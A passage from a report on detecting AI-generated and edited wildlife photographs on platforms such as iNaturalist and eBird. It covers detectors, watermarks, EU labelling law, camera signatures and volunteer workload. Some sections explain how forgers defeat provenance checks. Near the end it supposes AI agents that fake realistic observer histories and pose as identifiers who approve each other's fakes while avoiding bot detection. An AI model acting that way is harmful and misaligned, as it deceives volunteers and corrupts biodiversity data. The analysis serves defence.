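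Such detectors are only partly useful to a biodiversity platform. A detector trained on the right editing software could reveal that a sparrow photograph had been processed with it, which already breaks eBird's rules if the software reconstructed any detail. But it couldn't establish that a dark stripe beside the bird's throat was false, because a photograph in which the same software had changed nothing important would get much the same score.

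### How well people do

The alternative to software is to have volunteers look for generated images, and researchers have tested people's ability to do this many times. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), which used pictures of people, participants recognised 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones. Accuracy varied widely between images. Almost everyone recognised the least convincing fakes, but only 28% of answers accepted one real photograph as real.

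Few studies of how well people recognise generated images include animals. *AI Images vs. Real Photographs* tested cats, as well as faces and cars, but had only 36 participants, who answered correctly about 70% of the time. Most people have seen many cats, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would recognise generated images of less familiar animals, such as mayflies.

Training helps a little. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites experiments in which people classified faces with 48% accuracy before training and 59% after seeing examples of typical flaws. Subject knowledge may also help, but it isn't a reliable defence. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, 1,021 German undergraduates, some trained in reading microscope images of tissue and some who had never seen one, sorted eight genuine and eight generated pictures of mouse kidney.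 Even the trained students couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The researchers had made the fakes by adapting a generator with as few as three genuine images, which is worrying for rare species because people often assume that a shortage of photographs will keep fakes crude.

No published study seems to have tested whether naturalists can recognise generated images of wildlife, so the evidence is anecdotal. The Star's *Why scientists are worried about AI-generated photos of animals* (2025) shows a generated Beautiful Demoiselle, a damselfly, beside a real one. Anyone could identify the fake by counting its legs, because it has the wrong number. Its wings are also badly drawn and its antennae are too long.

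The more recent pictures in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, which a user had generated from scientific names alone, were harder to recognise. One participant couldn't tell some of the insects from photographs and found the vertebrates somewhat easier. Another thought the vertebrates looked suspiciously posed, but wouldn't immediately have taken them for fakes on iNaturalist. A third, who had spent two years learning the non-biting midges, said one generated midge had the wrong number of antennal segments, misplaced wing veins and odd genitalia, none of which an average user would notice, and another looked nothing like the species requested. A specialist can therefore still recognise generated images, at least when told to look, but most iNaturalist records are never seen by a specialist in the relevant family of flies.

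Another participant in that discussion thought several photographs of one animal from different angles would be the surest sign of a real encounter, because AI couldn't keep the animal consistent. Extra angles do make forgery harder, but they wouldn't be an obstacle for long, since image models can already take a reference picture and redraw its subject.

All these tests probably overstate how well people detect fakes, because participants knew that fakes were present, often in about half of the pictures. Identifiers get no such warning. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people might overestimate their ability because they remember the fakes they caught and never hear about the ones that fooled them.

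### The same detector on an archive and in a queue

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare fakes are in the collection it searches. The Next Web puts iNaturalist's collection at 610 million images. If 1 in 10,000 were generated, there would be 61,000 fakes, and a detector that catches 90% of them would flag about 55,000. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 6.1 million genuine images, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images would be fake.

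If the same detector screens 10,000 images, 5% of them fake, it catches 450 of the 500 fakes and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 genuine images. About 83% of its flags are therefore correct.

If a share *r* of the images is fake, and the detector catches a share *c* of the fakes with a false positive rate *f*, the share of flagged images that are fake is *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*). The table applies this formula to the assumed detector and to some detectors with measured rates. The measured rates come from other kinds of pictures, so they are only a rough guide for wildlife images.

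| Detector | Fakes caught | False positive rate | Flags that are right if 1 in 10,000 is fake | Flags that are right if 5% are fake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assumed detector | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 83% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, from Yu and colleagues | 60% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 67% |
| PE-518, from Yu and colleagues | 23% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Best older detector at this rate, from von Stryk and Keuper | 3.8% | 1% | 0.04% | 17% |

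The main obstacle to scanning everything would be having volunteers review the results, rather than computing power. Gushchin and colleagues report that the competition's second-placed detector processed about 2.2 images per second on one high-end processor. At that speed, 100 processors would get through iNaturalist's images in about a month.

The assumed detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one genuine image in 11,000, for even half of its flags across the whole archive to be right. A test with 638 genuine photographs is too small to establish a rate that low, since a single mistake would already be 0.16%. The true share of fakes may also be lower than 1 in 10,000. Users have marked only 2.3 images per million as suspected AI, and if that were the real share, about 1 in 4,800 of the assumed detector's flags would be right.

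A detector is therefore best used on small queues of uploads that are already in doubt, such as pictures that users have flagged, rarities that eBird's filter has held back, and other uploads from an account that has posted a confirmed fake. Nobody has measured the share of fakes in any of these queues, so the 5% is an assumption. This approach would also miss most generated pictures of common moths, because they will rarely enter a queue.

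Even there, a person should make the decision. A clean result is weak evidence that a picture is real. In the queue with 5% fakes, 4% of the images that PE-518 passed would still be fake. False alarms may also cluster. If a phone's automatic processing triggers a detector, the same honest owner will be flagged repeatedly, so ten flags on one account could have a single innocent cause.

### Watermarks

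Watermarks avoid much of this guesswork because the generator marks the images it makes. Google's system, SynthID, makes tiny changes to pixels across an image as a Google model produces it. People can't see the pattern, but Google's detector can. Users can give an image to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI created or edited it. The pattern is in the picture, unlike Content Credentials, which are a signed record attached to the file.

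A camera is unlikely to produce a watermark's pattern by chance, so false alarms should be much rarer than with a detector that looks for accidental traces. A watermark check is therefore better suited to scanning every upload. A platform would still want to measure the error rate on its own photographs first. With 610 million images, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 610 false alarms, which volunteers could manage.

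A positive result doesn't show how much of the picture is real. The mark records that a Google model produced the file, and a model that edits a photograph usually produces a whole new file. A real photograph with a brightened background can therefore carry the same mark as a picture of a bird that never existed. This left the user in *AI edited vs AI generated images* unsure whether to flag a picture or vote on it. An identifier needs the original photograph or an honest answer from the contributor to tell the two cases apart.

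A picture without a mark may still be AI-generated. It may come from another company's generator, from an open model that adds no mark, or from a time before marking began. Later processing can also weaken or remove a mark. A negative SynthID result for a moth picture means only that Google's detector didn't find Google's mark.

### What European law now requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form as artificially generated or manipulated. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems placed on the EU market from 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and older systems by 2 December 2026. The later deadline came from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish news report, confirmed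 on 2 December that the duty had taken effect.

Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. FEDIL adds that nobody has to label content published before the duty applied. The pictures already on iNaturalist will therefore stay unlabelled.

The wording "generated or manipulated" covers both a generated image of a mantis and a substantially altered photo of an oriole, and the mark doesn't have to show whether an image was generated or altered. The Act also exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user gave them. Some AI noise reduction probably falls under that exemption, even though eBird has found that noise reduction can add false feather detail.

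The duty falls on the companies that supply generators. It doesn't require contributors to declare edits or platforms to look for marks. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people who see a marked picture don't have access to the software that reads the mark. Identifiers can at least check for Google's mark through Gemini, one picture at a time. To check every upload, iNaturalist and eBird would need bulk access to each major company's detector, or a shared service that reads all the marks.

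## Camera metadata and signed photographs

Besides using detectors and watermarks to help find fakes, a platform can collect evidence that a photograph is genuine, starting with the EXIF data the camera writes into the file. This data usually includes the date and time, the camera's make and model, and settings such as shutter speed. Phones often add coordinates, frequently without the photographer's knowledge, according to EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education.

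### What EXIF can reveal

iNaturalist can fill in a record's date and place from a photograph's EXIF, but EXIF is weak evidence because nothing protects it. Free software can change the date, move the coordinates or copy every field from one file to another. A forger could take a real photograph in the right wood on the right morning, then copy its EXIF into a generated image of a moth. The fake would then have a plausible camera model, shutter speed and location.

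Missing or contradictory EXIF doesn't prove fraud either. In *Introduce new geoprivacy option "hide EXIF geolocation"*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, a user described collecting specimens in the field and photographing them at home. The record should give the collection site, but the EXIF gives the location of the user's house. The same user pointed out that anyone who dislikes this can strip the metadata from their pictures in bulk.

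EXIF metadata is more useful for checking photographs from people who aren't hiding anything. The date will usually show when a birdwatcher has added an old photograph to today's checklist. EXIF can also reveal some AI edits. The iPhone's Clean Up tool, which removes unwanted objects, writes "Modified with Clean Up" into the metadata, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18 marks up AI edits with “Apple Photos Clean Up” label*. A platform could easily search every upload for that label. Sending the photograph through WhatsApp removes the label, and a forger can delete it, but a contributor who doesn't know the rules has no reason to remove it.

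eBird asks contributors to keep accurate EXIF on photographs they edit or export, because it may need the data in future "to verify authentic images". It doesn't explain how it would do this. The safest use would be to ask the contributor about any discrepancy, since automatic rejection would penalise someone who photographed a beetle on the kitchen table.

### How a device signs a photograph

Content Credentials address EXIF's main weakness by adding a digital signature. The standard behind them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Sony and the BBC. The camera app on Google's Pixel 10, for example, signs every JPEG photograph it takes. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the design.

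First, the phone's security chip creates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and the public key can be shared with anyone. The phone then requests a certificate from a Google server, which checks that the phone and its camera app are genuine. If they are, the server issues the certificate, a small file confirming that the public key came from that phone.

When the user takes a photograph, the software calculates a hash, a short code based on the file's data. This code changes completely if a single pixel changes, unlike the perceptual hashes that help find copied pictures. The software puts the hash into a statement of how the file was made, for example that a camera captured it. The chip signs the statement with the private key, and the phone stores the statement, signature and certificate in the file.

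Anyone with suitable software can then check the photograph. The software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the statement. It also uses the public key to test the signature and checks that the certificate comes from an approved issuer. If someone has repainted a bird's wing or rewritten the statement without signing the file again, the check fails.

People can still edit a signed photograph. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own statement, with a new hash and signature, and keeps the earlier history. According to Google, its Photos app lists the most recent signer first and displays "Edited with AI tools" if generative AI has created new pixels. If another company's app recorded an edit without specifying whether it used AI, Photos displays "May have been edited by AI tools".

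Content Credentials could have helped with the image in which an Epaulet Oriole became a Red-winged Blackbird. Google's Gemini attaches them to the images it generates, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. If a contributor uploaded Gemini's file unchanged, a platform could read the credentials and ask for the original photo before anyone debated the species. But a screenshot of the image would not carry the credentials. C2PA deliberately made them removable because many ordinary programs discard metadata.

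### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular key signed the statement and that nobody has changed the statement or the image since. A verifier who also trusts the manufacturer's security can conclude that the image came through that manufacturer's camera software. None of this shows that the animal was wild, that it was identified correctly, or that the recorded location is correct.

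The simplest way around the system is to photograph a screen. Someone could use a Pixel 10 to photograph a generated mantis displayed on a good monitor. The signature would be valid, and the statement that a camera had captured the image would be true. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, which should detect a flat screen but presumably not a plastic model of an animal.

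Most devices sign a picture after their software has processed it, so the signature also covers any detail the software generated. The Pixel's statement varies with the camera mode, so it may show that the phone used generative zoom, but a verifier still couldn't tell which of a bird's feathers were real.

Apple (2026) argues that a compromised phone could replace or alter a picture before a conventional system signs it. Partly to deal with this problem, Apple introduced a feature called Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro. The camera sensor adds the first signature to the raw data before any other software can change it. If the photographer wants a viewable copy, Apple's servers check the signatures, apply the minimum processing and sign the result. The photographer then has an ordinary photograph and a reference image to compare it with.

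Comparing the ordinary photograph with the reference image would be very useful to an identifier. If a lizard had stripes in the ordinary photograph but not in the reference image, the phone or an editor must have added them. However, the feature works only with the main camera, so a distant bird would be a few pixels wide. The photographer also has to choose the mode beforehand and wait for the camera to restart in it (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*), and many animals will have moved by then.

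Gregory, who has worked on trusted camera apps at the human rights organisation WITNESS, considers this the most reliable capture method so far. But he notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens, a check that specialist camera apps have included for some time. Developers raised the same objection online, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

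Signed times are much better evidence than EXIF times, though their precision without a signal depends on the phone. An iPhone collects a signed time from Apple's servers every 15 minutes on average, and requests another after taking a photograph. Apple guarantees that the photographer took the picture between those two times. If the phone had no signal for a week, they could be a week apart. The Pixel 10 has a protected clock that runs offline as long as the phone stays on, so it should date photographs more precisely on a long trip through a rainforest.

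Neither system reliably establishes where a photograph was taken. Gregory approves of Apple's decision not to rely on location data, which can be inaccurate and can put a photographer in danger. That makes sense for a journalist, but location is part of an observation record. Even if a phone signed its coordinates, software or a radio transmitter might have supplied false ones. Signed photographs would therefore be better at exposing an old picture with a new date than at exposing a modern version of the Hastings Rarities, in which real birds were attributed to false locations.

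### Who signs photographs in late 2026

Few contributors own a device that signs ordinary photographs. Samsung's Galaxy S25 attaches credentials to images that its AI tools have generated or altered, according to TechRadar's *Samsung Galaxy S25 phones get Content Credentials support*. These credentials help to identify an AI-edited photograph of a sparrow, but they don't help to show that an unedited photograph is authentic. The iPhone 18 Pro costs at least $1,199, and at its launch in September 2026 nobody could take reference images with it in the European Union or China, according to Apple (2026).

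Camera manufacturers have mostly aimed their systems at professionals. Canon (2026) launched its system for news organisations in May, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony recently opened its service to individual photographers, who must buy a licence. The service covers still images but not video.

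On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera that added signed photographs and a bird-detection mode, which would have appealed to birdwatchers. Nikon described the signing service as mainly for media organisations and creators. Eight days later, it confirmed a fault in the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could sign images fraudulently. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

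Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that, even after the certificates were revoked, cameras that had the new software but hadn't since connected to Nikon's online service went on signing photographs. Online verifiers accepted those photographs because they didn't normally check for revoked certificates. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026. A biodiversity platform that relies on signatures will need to check for revoked certificates itself.

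The best count of Content Credentials in circulation comes from news websites. In its crawl of 1 July 2026, the IPTC checked 6,845 images and found credentials on 15, or 0.22%. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, OpenAI had signed six, the IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva two. None of these signers is a camera manufacturer. IPTC's *Metawatch* reports that by November the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40.

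According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, the sample consisted of one lead photograph from each of up to 20 recent articles per site. These are the images as published, and publishers' software often removes metadata before readers see them. In the September crawl, 89.3% of images had no embedded metadata, though some may have had credentials when they left the camera. The crawl therefore can't show how many cameras sign photographs, and it is even less informative about iNaturalist, where many pictures come straight from a phone. iNaturalist or eBird could get a much better figure by checking a week's uploads as they arrive.

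Biodiversity platforms are a long way from being able to treat missing credentials as a sign that an image may not be trustworthy, which the IPTC hopes will eventually be possible. Suppose 1 in 10,000 images is fake, and no fake has a valid camera signature. If 1% of genuine photographs are signed, about 1 in 9,900 unsigned images is fake, so a missing signature is almost useless as a warning. The figure rises to about 1 in 5,000 if half of genuine photographs are signed, and to only about 1 in 100 if 99% are.

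### What a platform would have to keep

iNaturalist removes EXIF from the photographs it serves. Users explained in *Is EXIF data automatically stripped from uploaded photos*, a forum discussion from 2020, that a downloaded copy contains none but that the photograph's own web page displays it. According to *Option to hide or remove photo metadata*, iNaturalist doesn't publicly display the coordinates there if the contributor has obscured the record's location or made it private. An identifier can therefore compare the camera's date with the claimed date, but a researcher who has only the downloaded photograph can't.

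Forum users also report that iNaturalist's upload process removes Content Credentials and stores only EXIF fields. The older accounts are consistent with this, but they were about EXIF and can't confirm it. Someone could test whether it is still true by uploading a signed Pixel photograph, downloading it and running the copy through a verifier. Even if the downloaded copy had no credentials, iNaturalist might still have the original file in private storage, so only its staff could settle the question completely.

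To use signatures, a platform would have to check each file before resizing it, because resizing changes the data and the hash no longer matches. The hash appears not to have matched for one of the 15 images in the IPTC's July crawl, which had been changed after signing. TikTok and LinkedIn already read credentials at upload. TikTok uses them to label AI-generated videos, and LinkedIn displays a symbol on signed images, although it strips the credentials from the copies that people see.

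The platform would then need to store the result with the record, including the signer, the time, any declared AI edits and the certificate. Storing the certificate lets the platform find every affected record if a manufacturer later withdraws its certificates, as Nikon did.

Keeping the original file as well would let somebody repeat the check with better software, but storage could be expensive. At an assumed 4 megabytes each, originals for 610 million images would take up about 2.4 petabytes. A platform could reduce the cost by keeping originals only when they have credentials or somebody has questioned the record.

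*Challenges in Using AI-Based Citizen-Generated Plant Observations as Forensic Evidence* (2025), by researchers in Montpellier, sets a higher standard for records that authorities might use in investigations, for example into illegal plant trading. It calls for a strong link between each file, the device and the contributor's identity, along with secure storage and a history of every change. That standard is reasonable for evidence in a prosecution, but applying it to every record of a common plant would deter a lot of volunteers for little benefit.

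### Privacy and hidden locations

An original file may contain the exact coordinates of a rare orchid or an owl's nest. iNaturalist hides these locations on its public pages, but a store of original files would give a thief or a careless employee another way to find them. One user in the 2020 discussion already left coordinates off sensitive photographs despite iNaturalist's privacy settings. A rule requiring intact originals for rare species would put the most pressure on people who have good reasons to remove the coordinates.

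Publishing signed originals would be worse because anyone could read any coordinates they contained. Deleting the coordinates would normally break the signature. C2PA has a method for removing sensitive details without breaking it, but the IPTC says few tools support this method properly. The IPTC advises news publishers to strip all existing credentials before publication and then sign a new statement containing only what they are willing to vouch for.

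iNaturalist could do the same. It could check the original privately, then publish a smaller copy with its own signed statement that the upload had a valid camera signature. The statement could leave out the coordinates and the photographer's name. Outsiders would have to trust iNaturalist's check, but they already trust it to hold the true location. The IPTC puts the cost of a certificate for an organisation's identity at hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the expense to come from fitting the signing system into existing software.

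Signing a photograph doesn't have to reveal who took it. The Pixel 10 uses a new key and certificate for every photograph, so nobody can link two pictures by comparing their keys. Apple's reference images all have the same Apple signature. Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom the IPTC quotes, argues that "you can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity", which is too strong if the question is only whether a real camera took the picture. He is right about the human side of a record, though, since neither the Pixel's system nor Apple's can show that the observer is honest. Some cameras disclose more. Nikon's manual lists the photographer among the details that its cameras can record.

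### Originals on request or photographs taken in the app

The easier option is to ask for originals only when a record is rare or in dispute. eBird's filters already flag unusual birds, and contributors need no special phone. This would work well for edits that weren't meant to deceive. If a reviewer had asked for the original behind Brazil's supposed Red-winged Blackbird, the contributor could have sent a picture of an oriole, which would have settled the question in minutes.

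It would work less well against a forger, who could fake the EXIF data or use a phone that signs its photos to photograph a generated image on a screen. Both take more effort than uploading a generated image, and the reviewer would have a full-size file to inspect. It would also miss most generated pictures of common moths, as would a detector used only on doubtful uploads.

The other option is to take the photograph inside the platform's own app. The picture would go directly from the camera into the record, so the contributor could not edit it first. Lynch and Hanna say that other Android developers can use the same security features as Google's camera app. iNaturalist could therefore build signed capture into its Android app, although in 2025 no iPhone app could reach the same C2PA security rating. The app could also record sounds, since the C2PA standard covers audio files, but a forger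 could still play an AI-generated song through a loudspeaker.

In-app capture suits someone photographing a beetle at arm's length, but it is useless to a birdwatcher with a long lens and a separate camera, or to someone who finds a good picture from 2009 on an old hard drive. A platform that required it would lose many of its best photographs. It would also exclude people whose older phones lack the security hardware, so regions where few people can afford new phones would supply even fewer accepted records. If in-app capture were optional, a forger could use the ordinary upload page, but researchers who study markings or behaviour could choose photographs whose origin is better documented.

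Requesting originals is therefore the better place to start, with signed capture as an option. The request should appear when the filter first flags a record, because the original may not last. Once an iPhone owner has developed a reference image, the phone moves the signed raw file to deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. eBird sometimes questions a record years later, when the contributor may have replaced the phone and kept only the edited copy.

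## What fails as submissions grow

Asking for an original photograph works well when one record is in doubt, but someone has to notice the problem, write to the contributor and check the reply. A platform can handle more uploads by paying for more computing to run filters, compare hashes, and check watermarks and signatures. But people have to name the organisms, review unusual birds and flag suspicious pictures. Most of them are volunteers, and their numbers don't automatically rise with uploads.

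### The work for each volunteer

In October 2025, iNaturalist's 400,000 active monthly contributors added over 6 million observations, according to FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. Shared equally, the identification work would have been 15 records each that month, but a small minority does most of it. In January 2022, 92% of iNaturalist's 2.5 million users only posted observations.

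The WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action* describes a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,500 identifiers who had each made at least 2,000 identifications. If they alone had to check all 6 million records each month, each person would have about 2,400 a month, or 80 a day. Other users help, so the real average is lower, but specialists can't easily pass records to people with different expertise, such as midge records to a birdwatcher.

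eBird's reviewers see only the records that its filters flag. The database grew from half a billion observations in 2018 to 2 billion in June 2025, or roughly 210 million a year. If the filters flagged 5% and eBird still had 1,300 reviewers, each would have received about 22 records a day. This is probably too high, since eBird may well have recruited more reviewers since 2018.

The table converts these loads into reviewing time. Thirty seconds is about the average for eBird's reviewers up to 2018. Three minutes is an assumed time for a reviewer who also opens the full record, looks through the contributor's other uploads and checks the picture for a watermark.

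| | Records per volunteer per day | At 30 seconds each | At 3 minutes each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| iNaturalist, 2025 uploads | 80 | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| iNaturalist, uploads doubled | 160 | 80 minutes | 8 hours |
| eBird, 2018–2025 average | 22 | 11 minutes | 66 minutes |
| eBird, uploads doubled | 44 | 22 minutes | 2.2 hours |

On iNaturalist, volunteers can only ever check a fraction of the uploads for authenticity. A keen volunteer might spend 40 minutes a day naming organisms, but hardly anyone could spend four hours a day checking whether the pictures are real.

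Identifiers were already falling behind in 2025. In *Identifications taking longer?*, a forum discussion from that August, users reported that uploads had risen sharply while the number of records the community identified had stayed about the same. A reply apparently from staff agreed that identification felt slower, but noted that many identifiers are outdoors during the northern summer. The season can't be the whole explanation, since a user in *Blog Post Discussion*, a thread about the December survey, put the totals at about 400,000 community identifications against 800,000 new observations.

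At that ratio, the backlog grows by 400,000 records for every 800,000 uploaded. If uploads doubled and identifications didn't, it would grow three times as fast, by 1.2 million records in the same period. Some of the backlog will never clear however many people help, because many photographs don't show enough detail to name a species. The same user counted 33 million records stuck at genus level.

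When the backlog is long, generated images may be confirmed sooner than genuine photographs. Identifiers choose what to look at, and they can confirm a sharp picture of a familiar species in seconds, while a blurry genuine photograph may wait for years. A forger can make a generated image as clear as they like. The backlog still keeps some fakes out of research, because records waiting for confirmation don't go to GBIF.

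iNaturalist is trying to recruit more identifiers. About 5,000 people made their first identification during a recent "ID-a-thon", according to a user in *Blog Post Discussion*. A user in *Some ID Statistics* credits the event with cutting the number of records without any identification by 34%. Beginners can usefully sort an unknown insect into "beetles", but they are unlikely to notice that a generated midge has misplaced wing veins.

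Experienced identifiers take longer to replace. A forum user noted that about 230 of those surveyed had joined iNaturalist in each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. Part of that drop reflects how long it takes to make 2,000 identifications. Those surveyed most often said they identify to learn and become better naturalists. Searching an account for signs of forgery teaches them little about nature, so they may not want to do much of it.

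### Contests and school quotas

During the annual City Nature Challenge, people around the world record wildlife near their cities for four days, mostly on iNaturalist. Project pages show the number of observations and species for each city. The 2025 event led to the best-documented case of bulk falsification on iNaturalist. The case mainly involved stolen photographs and false dates, not AI.

Cochabamba, Bolivia, reported the most species. Nearly eight months later, an iNaturalist curator (a volunteer with extra powers to deal with problems on the site) compared the original totals with the records that still counted as verifiable. The figures appear in the forum discussion *Changes to City Nature Challenge 2026*.

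| Cochabamba, 2025 | Original total | Still verifiable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observations | 109,423 | 28,287 |
| Species | 7,134 | 2,530 |
| Observers | 3,230 | 2,172 |

The 81,136 records that dropped out include cultivated plants that contributors may have photographed in good faith, so not all of them were fraudulent. The history of the leading accounts is stronger evidence of cheating. iNaturalist had suspended six of the top twelve contributors for extensive falsification, and four others had falsified at least one observation. The curator considered Cochabamba typical of the contest's problem projects.

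In *Large numbers of falsified observations for this year's City Nature Challenge*, users described similar trouble in Macau, including many suspected sockpuppets (extra accounts that one person controls) and schoolchildren who confirmed each other's wrong identifications. One user warned that a sockpuppet is hard to tell from a classmate who has posted nothing and agrees with whatever a friend posts. A Macau participant replied that local students had little experience of wildlife, and another user blamed poor instructions. Both could plausibly explain the wrong names, but not why someone would change the date on an old photograph.

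Cleaning up took far more effort than uploading. The curator had created about 11,450 copyright flags since the event, at least 95% of them for contest records. A user in *iNat Milestones* reported that people had made 5 million identifications on the 2025 contest's records, and half a million of the records were still casual.

Suspending an account doesn't remove its wrong identifications, as users complained in *City Nature Challenge 2025 ID residue* (2025). Under iNaturalist's two-thirds rule, it takes three correct identifications to outvote one wrong one, five to outvote two and seven to outvote three. Two friends can agree on a wrong name in seconds, and five other people then have to correct it.

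The contest also drove identifiers away. One prolific identifier in *Identifications taking longer?* called it a "tipping point" and stopped trying to identify every local record in their specialist group. Another regretted spending about two months on Cochabamba. The simple queue calculation assumes that volunteers keep working at the same rate, but many bad records can make them willing to identify fewer records later.

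AI images seem to have played only a small part. One user mentioned people uploading AI pictures of ladybirds, without saying how many or whether they came from the contest. A participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* said that AI images hadn't been a major problem there so far. If the same contributors had used generated images, the curators' job would have been much harder, because they couldn't have proved copying by finding the originals.

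Johnson and Jaecker-Jones, the contest's co-directors, announced changes in *City Nature Challenge 2026*. Casual records no longer count, project pages no longer say "Leaderboard", and cities appear alphabetically by default. The organisers also planned a working group on data quality, with a small stipend for identifiers who join. These changes are sensible because they reduce the reward for quantity. But a fake still counts towards the total until someone votes it down. That work took months in 2025, and the organisers fixed each city's 2026 results on 10 May, less than two weeks after the observation period ended.

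Students can have a similar motive outside contests if a teacher sets a quota. iNaturalist users call these students "duress users". A student who needs 30 species by a deadline may find it easier to generate images of the last ten than to look for them. Forum users have seen many students upload poor or copied records, but the idea that students generate images to meet a quota is still mostly conjecture.

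### Development sites and the limits of the motive

People in a planning dispute could gain much more than a place in a ranking. Opponents of a housing project might want a protected newt on record at the site, and the developer might want no sign of one. There seems to be no documented case of someone using generated images on a biodiversity platform for this purpose. The closest case described earlier is the botanist who planted rare species on Rum, but he did it to support a theory.

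Faking a species' presence would be easier than faking its absence. One picture is enough to put a newt on iNaturalist's map, but a lack of records may only mean that nobody looked. Someone faking an absence would have to discredit genuine records, perhaps by flagging the photographs as AI-generated. On eBird, they could also submit supposedly complete checklists that leave out the bird. A planning authority can guard against either kind of deception by sending a surveyor to the site, which is affordable for a single decision.

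Several participants in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* expect fakes to remain sporadic. They argue that iNaturalist pays nobody, reaches a small audience and has a separate leaderboard for each group of organisms, so leading one brings little fame. They also argue that AI scams and propaganda are easier to carry out elsewhere. One participant expects occasional fakes from unsophisticated "duress users" (people required to use the site, such as students), rather than large organised campaigns.

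This forecast is reasonable for ordinary use, and nobody has found an organised campaign of generated records. But Cochabamba shows that people will falsify thousands of records for very little reward, and generated images reduce the effort, so a weak motive may be enough. Bulk fakes seem most likely to arrive around contests and school deadlines, when the people who identify records are already busiest.

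### Looking at the whole account

Bulk fabrication leaves more evidence than a single fake. One sign is a sudden improvement in an account's photographs, which participants in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* would find more suspicious just after the release of a new AI model. They would also look for accounts that always seem to find rare or hard-to-photograph species.

Software could search for some of these patterns without using volunteers' time. It could sort each account's records by time and calculate the travel speed between consecutive records. For example, two photographs taken 300 km and 20 minutes apart would imply a speed of 900 km/h, which is impossible on foot.

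All these signs can have innocent explanations. A contributor may have bought a better lens, set the camera to the wrong time zone or shared an account with a class. Someone who travels to see rare birds will record a lot of them. iNaturalist's hidden locations can also make a contributor seem to have travelled when they haven't. A grid cell of 500 square kilometres is about 22 km wide, so two photographs of an orchid taken at the same spot could appear up to 31 km apart on the public map. iNaturalist's staff could avoid that error by using the true coordinates.

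These checks have the same base-rate problem as image detectors. If forgers are rare, most accounts that look odd will belong to honest people. A platform should therefore use these checks to decide whose records a person reviews first, and ask contributors for an explanation before suspending them.

An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, could avoid many of these mistakes. It could choose a real path, space its records at walking pace, report the same common species as other people there, and make most of its pictures mediocre. The team that audited eBird already built plausible histories by hand for 196 accounts, but an agent would greatly reduce the work. The ordinary records might do little harm themselves, but they would make a later false report of a rare species look like the work of an experienced local naturalist.

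Evidence from outside the account then becomes more valuable. One participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* thinks an observer's offline activity will matter when people decide whom to trust. Members of a local club may have walked with the observer, or another visitor may find the same plant. Such evidence can't be required of everyone, because many honest contributors live far from any club or prefer to go out alone.

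An agent could also pose as an identifier. A careful one could copy iNaturalist's own suggestions, confirm only easy species and occasionally admit that it wasn't sure. If several such accounts did mostly correct work, they could approve each other's fakes without any pair of accounts standing out. When a forum user worried about AI identifiers, another replied that they are usually easy to spot because general-purpose AI would post a lot of junk identifications, which may be true of careless bots.

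iNaturalist's community guidelines ban observations, identifications and comments that machines post without a human checking each one. They also warn that staff may suspend accounts that behave like machines, for example by adding content very quickly and ignoring messages. The rule covers careful agents too, but an agent that works slowly and answers politely won't show those signs. iNaturalist could look for groups of accounts that share an internet address or repeatedly agree with each other, though a school class might do both.

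### Whether to score people's reliability

iNaturalist counts a beginner's identification the same as an expert's, so some users want it to weight identifications by reputation. iNaturalist's *identification quality experiment update* used over 3,000 expert identifications to test whether past performance predicts accuracy. People earned a "win" when they were first to suggest a name the community later accepted, and a "fail" when the community disagreed with them.

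The model added up the wins and fails of everyone who had identified a record. When they had no wins or fails for that kind of organism, it predicted a 96% chance that the name was right. The chance rose to 99% with 200 wins and no fails, and fell to 62% with ten of each. Past performance is therefore informative, particularly as a warning that a name may be wrong. But one commenter pointed out that an expert can also get a fail for correcting a popular mistake, so a simple score could penalise the most knowledgeable person.

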